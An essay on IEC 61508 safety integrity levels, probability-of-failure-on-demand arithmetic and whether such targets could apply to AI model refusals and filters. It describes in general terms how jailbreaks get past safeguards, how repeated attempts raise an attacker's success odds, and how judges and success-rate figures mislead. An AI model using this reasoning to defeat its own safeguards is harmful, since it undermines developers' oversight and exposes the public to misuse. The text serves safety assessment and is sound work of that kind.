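# Safety integrity levels and failure-on-demand targets for AI safeguards

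## How industry sets and proves a failure target for a safety function

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade of reliability for equipment that exists to prevent accidents. There are four grades, from SIL 1 (the lowest) to SIL 4 (the highest), and each stands for a range of failure probabilities. The scheme comes from IEC 61508, a standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. Engineers apply it, or one of the industry standards derived from it, to equipment such as refinery shutdown valves, railway signals and machine guards. It is much less clear whether a similar scheme could work for AI safeguards, meaning the trained refusals and the filters that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Judging that requires knowing what a SIL means in a chemical plant and what evidence supports it.

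IEC 61508 grew out of a debate about using software in safety systems. *Functional Safety*, a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (Lundteigen, 2026), describes how plants before the 1980s ran their emergency logic on electromechanical relays. Relays were familiar, and an engineer could trace what they would do. When programmable controllers arrived, many specialists doubted that they should be trusted with safety. A software fault could stay hidden for a long time until a particular operating condition triggered it, and programs were so easy to change that an update might introduce a new fault. Industry still wanted the controllers for their diagnostics and flexibility, and IEC 61508 set the conditions for using them.

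### From a hazard to a number

A tank in a chemical plant might separate flammable gas from liquid under pressure. The gas is the hazard, which in these standards means a potential source of harm. An ordinary control system holds the pressure steady by adjusting an outlet valve. Occasionally the control fails, for example because the valve sticks shut, and the pressure rises above what the tank can withstand. If the plant's engineers expect this to happen 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, then without further protection they would have to expect an explosion about that often.

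So they add a safety function, an action that brings the plant to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a specified hazardous event threatens. A second pressure sensor, separate from the control system, sends readings to a small safety computer, which shuts a valve on the inlet when the reading gets too high. Each occasion when the plant needs this function is called a demand. Here a demand comes once in ten years, and the valve doesn't move in between, so it could be stuck without anyone knowing.

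How reliable the function has to be depends on the tolerable risk, that is, on how often the people responsible are prepared to see this accident happen. Zero is not available. Suppose they settle on 5×10⁻⁵ a year, or once in 20,000 years. An accident takes a demand and a failure together, so

accident frequency = demand frequency × PFD

where PFD, the probability of failure on demand, is the probability that the function does not do its job when a demand arrives. Dividing 5×10⁻⁵ by 0.1 gives a PFD of 5×10⁻⁴. The function may fail on one demand in 2,000 and no more often, which puts it in the band for SIL 3. Lundteigen works a similar overpressure case, with a starting frequency of once in five years and a target of once in 10,000, and gets the same factor of 2,000.

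Choosing the tolerable frequency is harder than the arithmetic. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the first part of the edition now in force, does not supply that frequency, set a level for any particular function, or prescribe how to find one. The tolerable frequency comes instead from companies, regulators and custom. In offshore oil and gas, according to Lundteigen, operators often accept the loss of a main safety feature, such as the escape ways or the control room, no more than once in 10,000 years, and typically set a limit ten times stricter for each single event that could cause it. British practice adds a middle region of risk, in which an operator has to keep making improvements until their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Lundteigen acknowledges that setting any such threshold means accepting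 some deaths, if only rarely.

A SIL therefore means very little without its demand rate and tolerable risk. If the same SIL 3 valve protects a tank that overpressures once a year instead of once in ten years, accidents become ten times as frequent.

The plant could instead use a shutdown function with a PFD of 10⁻² and back it with a mechanical relief valve that fails on at most 5% of demands. Their combined PFD is again 5×10⁻⁴, provided that no single cause disables both. Lundteigen adds that the calculation leaves no margin for uncertainty or lack of knowledge.

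A failure target applies to a single safety function with a detailed written specification. IEC 61511, the standard for the process industry, requires the specification to include the safe state, the expected sources and rate of demands, the response time and the criteria for success, among more than twenty other items. One of Lundteigen's examples is a gas detection function at SIL 2. It starts when gas reaches the detector and ends when the control node has turned the measurement into an alarm or a trip command. In general areas, the low alarm may be set no higher than 20% of the concentration at which the gas can ignite. The detector has to respond in under 5 seconds, and the operator's screen has to show the alarm within 2 seconds after the reading crosses the limit. The expected demand rate, from leaks, is less than one a year. With this much detail, two engineers reading the record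 of a particular day would rarely disagree about whether the function had failed.

### The four levels

IEC 61508 has one set of failure-target bands for safety functions with rare demands and another for those with frequent or continuous demands.

| SIL | Low demand: average PFD | Risk reduction factor (1/PFD) | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
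| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The dividing line is about one demand a year. The tank's shutdown valve is needed far less often than that, while many railway signalling functions are needed far more often because they keep trains apart as part of normal running. A year has 8,760 hours, so the upper limit for SIL 3 in the right-hand column, 10⁻⁷ per hour, is equivalent to one dangerous failure in roughly 1,140 years.

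The unit changes from failures per demand to failures per hour because of how hardware fails. A valve that jams stays jammed until somebody repairs it. If demands are rare, a technician will probably find the jam before the next demand, so the risk depends on the fraction of time that the valve spends broken. If demands come every day, the first one after the jam causes an accident, however many the valve handled before, so accidents cannot outnumber breakdowns. The 2003 text of IEC 61511, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009), notes that above one demand a year, the rate of hazardous events will be no higher than the function's own rate of dangerous failure. At one demand a year the two columns nearly agree, since a PFD of 10⁻³ means 0.001 accidents a year and 10⁻⁷ failures an hour means about 0.0009. This reasoning assumes that a device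 works until it breaks and then stays broken.

The table's limits are deliberate at both ends. A system with a PFD above 0.1 falls outside the scheme. For the same reason, engineers may credit an ordinary control system with some protective effect, but they may not claim that it fails less than one time in ten. At the other end, nobody may claim a PFD below 10⁻⁵, or fewer than 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour, for a single safety-related system. IEC bases this lower limit on its judgement of what relatively complex systems, such as programmable ones, can achieve at present, and allows that simple systems might do better. Lundteigen reports that some industries rule out SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and run anything at that level, while railway signalling relies on it because there is no other protection to provide part of the risk reduction.

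### How hardware earns its figure

Only dangerous failures, those that could leave the safety function unable to act, count against the target. If the tank's sensor fails in a way that shuts the inlet valve for no reason, the plant loses a day's production but nobody gets hurt. Engineers call that a safe failure. Modern instruments check their own circuits and detect some dangerous failures, so technicians can repair the fault or stop the plant. The PFD comes mostly from the dangerous failures that go undetected.

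The remedy is the proof test. At fixed intervals, technicians exercise the whole function to find out whether it still works, and they repair whatever does not. Suppose that undetected dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ and that T hours pass between tests. Right after a test the function works. After t hours, the probability that it has silently failed is 1 − e^(−λt), and as long as this is small it is close to λt. A demand may come at any moment between two tests, so the figure that matters is the average of λt from 0 to T. That gives

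average PFD ≈ λT/2

A λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour means one undetected dangerous failure in about 114 years of service. With a test once a year, the formula gives 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, or about 4.4×10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 range.

The tank needs 5×10⁻⁴, so this equipment's probability of failure on demand is nearly nine times too high. Testing more often could close the gap, but the interval would have to drop to 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and few plant managers would welcome that if each test interrupts production. Better self-checking would also help. If all dangerous failures occur at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and the diagnostics catch 90% of them, the undetected rate is the 10⁻⁶ per hour used in the example. Catching 99% would cut that rate to 10⁻⁷, and the yearly test would then be enough.

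Or the engineers could install two complete sets of equipment, either of which can shut off the inlet alone. The function then fails only if both are broken at once. If they break independently, the average PFD is (λT)²/3, or about 2.6×10⁻⁵ with yearly tests, which would raise a pair of SIL 2 devices to SIL 4. That figure is unreliable because it leaves out failures that strike several channels together. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016), a paper on protecting the particle accelerator at the SLAC laboratory in California, observes that such failures usually dominate once a system has redundancy. Part 6 of the standard (IEC, 2010) includes a method for adding hardware-related common causes to the calculation.

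These calculations all depend on λ, which companies take from data handbooks, manufacturers' certificates or their own maintenance records. There is no agreement on how much field history is enough when a manufacturer wants to rely on it. Lundteigen cites a suggestion from exida, a certification company, of 30 million operating hours across at least ten different applications. With 1,000 units in service, that takes 3.4 years, and the manufacturer depends on customers to record failures properly. A new version of the hardware or software can make the whole record useless.

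Operators also have to keep checking the figure after the plant starts up. They must log and classify failures, recalculate the PFD from the rates they observe, and replace equipment or shorten the test interval if the result falls outside the band. This is perhaps the most persuasive thing about the hardware side of the scheme, because twenty years of maintenance records can show that the predicted number was wrong.

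### Failures that no proof test finds

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 39 seconds into its flight sequence. According to Carrone, a guidance computer shut itself down because a 64-bit number it was converting was too large to fit into 16 bits. A backup running alongside it, with identical hardware and software, had already shut down for the same reason one data cycle (72 milliseconds) earlier. The code came from Ariane 4, a rocket with different requirements.

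No part in either computer had worn out or broken. The standards call such a failure systematic, meaning that it comes from the design and recurs whenever its trigger does. The formula λT/2 describes only random failures, which come from wear or physical chance. It can't sensibly be applied to the Ariane fault, which had no rate λ because it was present from the day somebody decided to reuse the code. Testing more often, which shortens T, would not have helped, because a test without the trigger passes every time. The second computer didn't help either, because it had the same fault. In a sense the fault did have a probability of failure on demand, the share of flights on which the number grows too large, but that share depended on the rocket's trajectory. It was evidently negligible on Ariane 4 and close to 100% on Ariane 5.

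Software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic. Carrone concludes that engineers cannot calculate a program's reliability by adding up random failure rates, as they do for valves and relays. Even when the physical components are good, people can make mistakes in specifying, designing, installing and using the system. Lundteigen also warns that a PFD does not account for every type of failure.

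For this reason a SIL is more than a failure figure. It has three parts, and a function has to satisfy all of them.

The failure figure is the PFD or hourly rate from the table. For the tank, the figure for the whole chain from sensor to valve must be 5×10⁻⁴ or less.

Architectural constraints are minimum amounts of redundancy, which apply whatever the calculated PFD turns out to be. They depend on how well engineers understand a device and on its safe failure fraction, the share of its failures that are either safe or caught by diagnostics. A smart pressure transmitter with a processor inside usually counts as a device whose failure modes nobody knows completely. If its safe failure fraction is 85%, a single one is good enough for SIL 1 only. SIL 2 takes two, and SIL 3 takes three, any one of which can trip the system. Lundteigen compares the rule to brake pads. Calculated PFDs tempt people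 into optimistic failure rates and designs that are too simple, and the constraints limit the damage if the rates are wrong. (A manufacturer with an extensive record of field data may follow a more lenient rule.)

Systematic capability is a rating of how well a component's development process guards against systematic failure. The standard lists techniques for specifying, designing, programming and checking, and requires more of them, or more thorough use of them, as the SIL rises. Very roughly, a SIL 3 device is one whose makers followed the development process the standard prescribes for SIL 3.

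The third part has much weaker support than the first. IEC acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but in the same sentence it permits a claim that the function has achieved its target failure measure if the developers have met all the requirements. So an engineer may write 5×10⁻⁴ on the certificate although only the part of that number that covers random failures is calculated. The rest is inferred from the quality of the work, an inference that IEC bases on experience and judgement from industry.

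Carrone points out that if a SIL sets the target, it should also measure what the developers achieved, but if nobody can confidently derive a failure rate for the software, there may be no way to prove that they met the target. A defender of the standard can reply that the aim is only to make systematic failures negligible next to random ones, that safety engineers have worked with the rule for decades, and that a disciplined process surely removes some faults. That seems fair, though it justifies the required techniques better than the numerical target, and it works best where the software is small and does something simple, like comparing a pressure with a limit.

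### Who applies which standard

IEC 61508 covers any industry, but in practice it is mostly a standard for manufacturers. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* lists among its main roles today the development of products such as controllers and process instruments, and niche uses that have no standard of their own. IEC 61511 applies the same principles to refineries, chemical works, paper mills and similar plants, and is written for the people who design, assemble and run safety systems there. They buy a pressure transmitter that already has a SIL certificate or a good enough record in earlier use, and are responsible for how they integrate, configure, test and maintain it. Software is divided between the two standards as well. A plant engineer may write shutdown logic under IEC 61511 in a restricted programming language, but anyone who writes the transmitter's internal code, or uses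 a general-purpose language, must follow IEC 61508.

The "IEC 61511:2026" now listed in catalogues is a pack of existing documents, not a new edition. IEC (2026) put it on sale on 13 February. Its five documents are the main part from 2016 with its 2017 amendment, two parts of guidance from 2016, and technical reports from 2018 and 2020. IEC (2024) had sold the same five as "IEC 61511:2024". Both sets are 1,411 pages long, and the technical requirements have not changed.

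Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508's first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027. The listed changes include a clearer distinction between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability its developers have achieved, and a clarification of how the scope relates to AI.

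Under either standard, people other than the builders have the final say on a system. Certification companies such as exida and the German TÜV organisations examine products. A complete installation undergoes a functional safety assessment, an independent review that IEC 61511 requires before start-up and at regular intervals during operation, for example every five years. Lundteigen describes one or two people who prepare for a few days, spend a day or two on site, and spot-check the main documents: the hazard analysis, the specification, the SIL calculation, and the training records. They check whether the work followed the standard but do not measure the PFD again.

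### Safeguards on AI models

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learns from an enormous amount of text and can pick up knowledge that its developer does not want it to pass on, such as how to make weapons or break into computers. Developers use several safeguards to keep the model from sharing this knowledge. In refusal training, they reward the model for declining dangerous requests and answering harmless ones. The resulting tendency to refuse is a property of the whole model, so engineers cannot isolate it and test it separately. Filters are separate programs, often smaller models trained for the purpose. An input filter checks the user's request, an output filter checks the model's answer, and either can stop the exchange. The company may also monitor accounts and ban people who keep trying to obtain dangerous information.

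A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, such as disguising the request, wrapping it in a story, or rewording it until a version works. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests in a domain, so someone who has found one does not need to search again for each new request.

In the standards' terms a jailbreak is a systematic failure, because the weakness was there from the moment training ended and did not come from wear. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt may fail on one try and succeed on the next. But unlike the chance that a valve has worn out, this chance does not grow with time since the last test, so λT/2 does not measure it. If a refusal or a filter is to have a failure figure, almost all the evidence has to come from the part of the scheme that deals with systematic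 failures, which IEC admits it cannot in general quantify.

People still want figures because a developer's safety argument can come to depend on its safeguards. As long as a model is too weak to give serious help with, say, a biological weapon, its developer can argue that little harm would follow even if every safeguard failed. Once the developer has to assume that the model could give such help, safety depends on the safeguards, and "we have strong filters" is no more adequate an answer than "we have a good valve" would be at the refinery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year make a serious attempt to get dangerous help, and that society would tolerate one success in a hundred years. The safeguards together could then fail on only one attempt in 100,000. That is a PFD of 10⁻⁵, the lowest that IEC 61508 lets anyone claim for a single system. Safeguards that stopped 99%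 of attempts would let ten through every year. Counting the other obstacles between a chatbot's answer and a real attack would relax the requirement, perhaps by a lot, but checking whether the safeguards meet it would still require an estimate of their failure probability.

The split between manufacturer and user does not carry over well to AI either. A company that trains a model, builds its filters and runs the service plays both roles, which the two standards treat separately, and it may change the product every few months. The most important difference is that people who write jailbreaks search for a safeguard's weak spots, whereas pressure in a tank doesn't adapt to a valve's. IEC 61508 was not designed for deliberate attacks. Its third edition requires engineers to consider malevolent action in the hazard and risk analysis, but it sets no further requirements of its own on the subject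 and refers them to separate security standards.

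## What would count as a demand and a failure for a refusal or filter

The claim that a filter works can't be tested without definitions of a demand and a failure. A gas detector has clearly failed if it takes seven seconds to respond and its specification allows five. But suppose somebody asks a chatbot forty times for help with a weapon and gets thirty-nine refusals and one answer that is partly wrong. Depending on the definitions, that could be one failure in forty demands, one failure in one demand, or no failure at all.

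### The figure depends on the attackers

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies the vocabulary of safety software to services built on language models. In the simplest case, where a system always responds to the same input in the same way and starts afresh each time, the probability of failure on demand is

PFD = Σ P(x) × O(x)

The sum runs over every possible demand x. P(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, and these probabilities make up the operational profile. O(x) is 1 if the system fails dangerously on x and 0 if it doesn't. Setting O(x) requires an oracle, which is a rule, a person or another model that judges the outcome. Chatbots answer with some randomness, so for a safeguard O(x) would have to be the probability that it fails dangerously on x.

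Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the people who seek dangerous help ask for it directly and always get a refusal. Another 9% use an old jailbreak that works 1% of the time, and the last 1% use a new one that works half the time. The PFD is 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.6%. Then somebody posts the new jailbreak on a forum, and now 20% use it, 10% use the old one, and 70% ask directly. The PFD rises to about 10%, even though the filter hasn't changed.

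In ordinary software, faults that are rarely triggered matter little. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM products in which normal use would trigger about a third of the observed faults only once every 5,000 years or so each. Fixing a hundred of those faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that appears every five years prevents 0.2. This reasoning doesn't apply to jailbreaks, because attackers deliberately search for inputs that normal users would stumble on only once in 5,000 years.

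Zhao also compares safety software with language-model services point by point. The main differences are these:

| | Safety software under IEC 61508 | Language-model service |
|---|---|---|
| One demand | One call on the safety function | One bounded task, perhaps several turns long |
| Failure | The specified function does not happen | Wrong, unsafe or unfinished answers of varying severity |
| Oracle | Specification, logs and the state of the plant | Rules, people or models, which may disagree or share a bias |
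| Operational profile | Justified for a particular plant | Shifts with users, languages and contexts |
| Independent tests | Plausible with a fixed version and proper resets | Doubtful, because shared users and earlier turns link the outcomes |
| What can end the claim | A change in software, hardware, plant or demands | Also a change in prompts, filters, routing or the judge |

Zhao has services like customer support in mind and acknowledges the method's limits. Attackers can choose their inputs in response to the defences, so the risk they pose may not follow any profile that a tester sampled from. A low average failure probability does not by itself establish safety or security. Those need separate arguments, which reliability claims complement but don't replace. A PFD for a safeguard can therefore describe only a stated population of attackers using stated methods, and sampling can't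 show what attackers will try next year.

### One prompt or a whole campaign

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new filter on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 blocks one known jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". How good that is depends a great deal on what a case is. If it is a single prompt, an attacker can simply try again. When each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

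1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try independently has a probability p of 1% of getting through, 63% of attackers who try 100 times will get through at least once, as will 95% of those who try 300 times. To keep an attacker's chance of getting through at least once in 1,000 tries to 10⁻³, p must be about 10⁻⁶, which is 10,000 times lower than 1%. A thousand tries may take little work if a program writes the prompts.

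Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published attack success rates usually give the share of harmful goals that the attack reached, not the share of attempts that worked. In one published comparison, a new jailbreak method scored 89% and its rival 31%, but the new method was allowed 392 answers per request and the rival only one. If one success in 392 answers is enough, a request that succeeds 1% of the time would count as broken in 98% of cases.

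The weak point of the retry formula is its assumption that every try has the same chance of success. Two filters may both stop 99% of prompts on average. With the first, every request has a 1% chance of getting through each time, so repeating a request makes success more likely. With the second, one request in a hundred always gets through and the others never do, so repeating a request gains nothing. Chouldechova and colleagues saw something of this in two Llama 2 models. As they made the models' output more random, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at most settings, but the rate for at least one success in 49 answers rose. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, which can make failures more likely than the formula predicts. The failure rate against persistent attackers therefore has to be measured in experiments with repeated attempts, because a per-prompt average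 doesn't determine it.

The most useful unit to count as a demand is the campaign, meaning all the attempts one attacker makes towards one harmful goal, across any number of conversations and accounts. It is the closest counterpart to the rising pressure in the tank. A single conversation is too small a unit because a refused attacker can open another one, and an attacker is too large a unit if the same person pursues several goals.

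Campaigns are harder to count than prompts because a developer can see accounts and text but can't directly see who is behind them or what they intend. Campaigns also need a length limit, because under the independence formula the probability of failure approaches 1 as a campaign gets longer, for any filter with a non-zero p. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a similar unit, the misuse attempt, in which a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by a particular route. This definition is specific enough to use, but a figure based on it leaves out experts, well-funded groups and anyone who gives up within two weeks.

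### Forbidden text or useful help

A measure of risk would count an answer as a failure only if it gives help that makes harm more likely. No one can judge this from the answer alone, because it depends on who is asking, what they already know and what other resources they have. Counting any forbidden text as a failure is easier, but it is a poor guide to danger because much of what a policy forbids is harmless or available in a library.

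Test sets can be flawed even under the easy rule. Chouldechova and colleagues read 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large jailbreak study. Some of those in the adult-content category asked for things like tips on using dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that one would clearly violate the provider's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were plainly fine. The jailbreak study had reported a success rate of over 80% in that category for two OpenAI models, but it is unclear what that rate measured.

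A graded scale is a reasonable compromise. Clymer and colleagues score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model with its safeguards removed). They also count how many requests from a representative set an attacker gets answered, since a dangerous project needs many answers and one alone may help little. Somebody still has to decide what score and how many answered requests count as a safeguard failure, and the PFD depends on that choice.

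The severity of a failure also matters. IEC 61508 handles severity by assigning each safety function to a particular hazard, but one AI filter may have to stop help with both petty fraud and nerve agents. Anthropic has published a list of the types of cyber harm that Fable 5's filters are and are not meant to prevent, along with a draft framework for grading jailbreaks. That list is a start on a specification. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has proposed a rating scheme similar to the one security teams use for software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by the capability an attacker gains, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. These grades could define the severity in a failure claim, but they don't provide the probability of failure.

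Without an agreed definition, people argue about severity after the event. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave describes how developers respond to findings from FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several of them before release. The developers listen, but they dispute how serious a finding is and decide on their own when to fix it.

The oracle causes trouble of its own when failures are rare. If α is the true failure rate, a judge that catches a share TPR of real failures and wrongly flags a share FPR of harmless outcomes will on average report

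measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally safe models can get different scores. The formula has a worse consequence at the low failure rates that SILs specify, where a judge's false alarms can far outnumber the real failures. If the true failure rate is 10⁻³, and the judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of other answers, the measured rate is about 1.1%. That is eleven times the true rate, and nearly all of it comes from false alarms. People can remove most of the false alarms by checking every flagged answer. The failures that the judge missed are harder to recover, particularly if it misses a whole kind of failure.

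### The version and the expiry date

In a language-model service, the system under test includes the model's weights, its hidden instructions, the settings that control randomness, the filters, and the routing that decides which model answers. Changing any of these can invalidate earlier evidence, and Zhao cites research that found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. The system also includes account bans, because they limit how many times an attacker can try. If a filter lets 1% of prompts through, an attacker has a 63% chance of success in 100 tries, but only about 10% if a ban stops them after ten and they can't open another account.

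Some safeguards change faster than anyone could test them. In the hypothetical service that Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer retrains the model and filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, so a claim about one fixed version would be out of date the next day. Their claim also covers the process: the developer keeps testing after release and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk crosses the limit. They allow one month for this, a period they call arbitrary. This is sensible, but the failure figure now depends partly on whether the developer's staff notice a problem and act in time, which also has to be tested.

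Once these choices are made, "the filter works" might become the following claim, with made-up numbers. Among novices who spend between two weeks and three months on a campaign and send at most 1,000 prompts, fewer than one in 1,000 gets answers scoring 0.5 or more to half of a fixed set of weapons questions. The claim is made with 95% confidence and applies to the service as configured on 1 December. It expires after a month, or sooner if the model, filters or ban rules change or a new universal jailbreak appears.

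A claim in this form can turn out to be false or unsupported. In Zhao's invented example, a customer-support service must keep seriously wrong or harmful responses to fewer than 2.5% of conversations. The measured rate is 1.8%, but the upper end of the 95% confidence range is 2.9%, so the service doesn't pass. The true rate may well be below 2.5%, but the tests haven't shown that it is.

### Wrongly blocked requests

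A filter that blocks everything has a PFD of zero, so a PFD claim also needs to include the share of harmless requests that the safeguard refuses. Wrongly refusing a request is like a spurious trip in a plant, where a safe failure causes a needless shutdown. The SIL bands don't limit spurious trips, but these trips can still affect safety because shutting down and restarting are among the riskier things a plant does. A wrong refusal can also do harm, for instance when a nurse asks about an overdose or an engineer needs to understand a security hole to fix it.

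Even a small error rate produces many wrong blocks. Suppose a service handles a billion harmless conversations a year and wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, or one million. If it also faces 10,000 real campaigns, about 99% of the cases it stops are innocent even if it catches every attacker, so banning people on the strength of one block would be a bad policy.

Making the filter stricter usually lowers the PFD but raises the number of wrong blocks, so a developer who reports only one of the two figures gives little information about how well the filter works. The rate of wrong blocks is easier to measure. Harmless requests arrive in huge numbers and their senders aren't trying to fool the filter, so sampling from real use works about as well as it does for ordinary software.

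### From a tolerable risk to a target

The calculation for the tank needs one more factor here, for the obstacles that remain between an answer and an attack:

catastrophes per year = campaigns per year × PFD × chance that a success leads to catastrophe

If there are 10,000 serious campaigns a year, each success has a 10⁻⁴ chance of leading to catastrophe, and the tolerable frequency is 10⁻³ catastrophes a year (one in a thousand years), the PFD can be no higher than 10⁻³. The safeguards may therefore fail in at most one campaign in a thousand. These inputs are illustrative.

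The result is very sensitive to these inputs. If one success in a hundred led to catastrophe, the PFD would have to be 10⁻⁵. The inputs also depend on each other. People who get past good safeguards are probably more skilled or persistent than the average attacker, which makes them more likely to succeed with the rest of the plan. Clymer and colleagues also expect some people to give up when evading the safeguards takes too long, which would reduce the number of campaigns.

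Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, attempt a similar calculation for cyberattacks. For each route of attack, they multiply the number of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success, then subtract the harm expected without AI. They treat safeguards and access rules as reducing exposure relative to a publicly available model. With their central inputs, keeping the additional harm below a billion dollars a year would require cutting exposure to about 1.5% of the level for a publicly available model. They describe this figure as illustrative, and several inputs are their own placeholders. For biological weapons, where a failure target is perhaps most wanted, they found the evidence too thin to support any number.

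### Ten thousand demands a year

A safeguard that faces 10,000 campaigns a year, or one every 53 minutes, operates in high-demand mode, so its SIL depends on how often it fails per hour. With a PFD of 10⁻³, which is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3 in low-demand mode, it would fail ten times a year, or about 10⁻³ times an hour. That is about a hundred times the upper limit for SIL 1, the lowest level, which is 10⁻⁵ an hour. To reach SIL 1, the safeguard could fail no more than once in eleven years, which would take a PFD of roughly 9×10⁻⁶.

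The risk is the same in both descriptions, one expected catastrophe in a thousand years, but they differ in how much of the protection comes from the safeguard. In this example the safeguard reduces the risk by a factor of 1,000, and the difficulty of turning information into a catastrophe reduces it by a further factor of 10,000. An engineer who accepted the second factor would conclude that ten failures a year are tolerable and that the function needs no SIL. But nobody has certified that factor. It depends on laboratory skills, the supply of materials and the police, none of which the developer controls, and better AI models could reduce it.

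The hourly column doesn't fit safeguards well either, because it is based on the assumption that accidents can't outnumber breakdowns. Hundreds of people can use a working jailbreak before the developer notices, and each of them counts as another failure, so the number of new jailbreaks per hour doesn't limit the harm.

Railways already work with hourly targets. They do not currently rely on AI to detect obstacles on the track, and *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes this to their need for high SILs.

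It would be better to leave the SIL label off. A developer that advertised "SIL 3" because its safeguards stop a little more than 99.9% of campaigns would imply that they are as dependable as equipment like the tank's shutdown valve, which faces a demand once in ten years and fails on one in 2,000. With 10,000 campaigns a year, the safeguards would fail about 200,000 times as often as the valve. The PFD is still useful if the developer always states it per campaign, along with the expected number of campaigns.

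### Who decides what is tolerable

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 10⁻⁶ is broadly acceptable. The illustrative 10⁻³ catastrophes a year looks lax by comparison, especially as a catastrophe would kill many people. Tightening it to 10⁻⁶ would require a PFD of 10⁻⁶, which is lower than IEC 61508 allows anyone to claim.

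AI developers mostly do not state a tolerable frequency. Their safety frameworks, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes them, set capability thresholds, and the developer adds safeguards when a model can do certain dangerous things. These thresholds determine when safeguards are needed, but not how often they may fail. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, which Anterola and colleagues quote from the September 2025 version of its framework, refers to "sufficient uplift" and "additional expected harm at severe scale" without giving a number for either. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticizes the phrase "meaningful uplift" in biology for the same reason, saying that it identifies the right concern but has no number that anyone could enforce.

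Where numbers do appear, they describe severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that xAI set a threshold of more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage, and that OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. No developer in the review combined severity with a probability. The tank calculation needs both, and the PFD comes from the probability.

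Many developers measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a baseline such as a competitor's model or the world without the new model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if the baseline moves up with every release, total risk can grow a great deal without any single release looking dangerous. A fixed limit per developer would not cap total risk either. If ten companies were each allowed 10⁻³ catastrophes a year, together they would be allowed one per century.

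Other statements of risk are in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates various risks as "low" or "very unlikely". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that the company moved one rating from "very low" to "low" after several cybersecurity incidents. The change could mean that the estimated risk rose by a factor of two or a hundred, so no one could derive a failure target from it.

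Anterola and colleagues note that no law or other instrument currently enforces a common minimum standard. California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, but they say it penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework. They name the EU's code of practice under the AI Act as one way a common minimum might become enforceable. FAR.AI proposes a voluntary minimum standard alongside *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares models by what an attacker has to spend. The standard lists defences that some developers already run, but does not set a failure rate.

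*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that the acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI should be decided publicly, rather than by engineers or self-certifying companies, and that no major jurisdiction has set one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a similar view in its *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), which accepts that weighing risks against benefits "requires inclusive public discourse". In the meantime, a developer that wants a failure target has to choose its own tolerable risk, and it can choose one its safeguards already meet.

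## Evidence from how the safeguard was built

A developer that has chosen a failure target still needs evidence that its safeguards meet it. For ordinary software, most of the evidence under IEC 61508 concerns how people made the program. An assessor wants to know whether there was a written specification, who reviewed the design, which coding rules the programmers followed, and how much of the program the tests exercised. If the answers are good enough for the required level, the software passes, and nobody has to measure how often it fails. (The standard also has a statistical route for software with a long record of use, and IEC has revised the annex on it for the third edition.)

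### How the required techniques tighten

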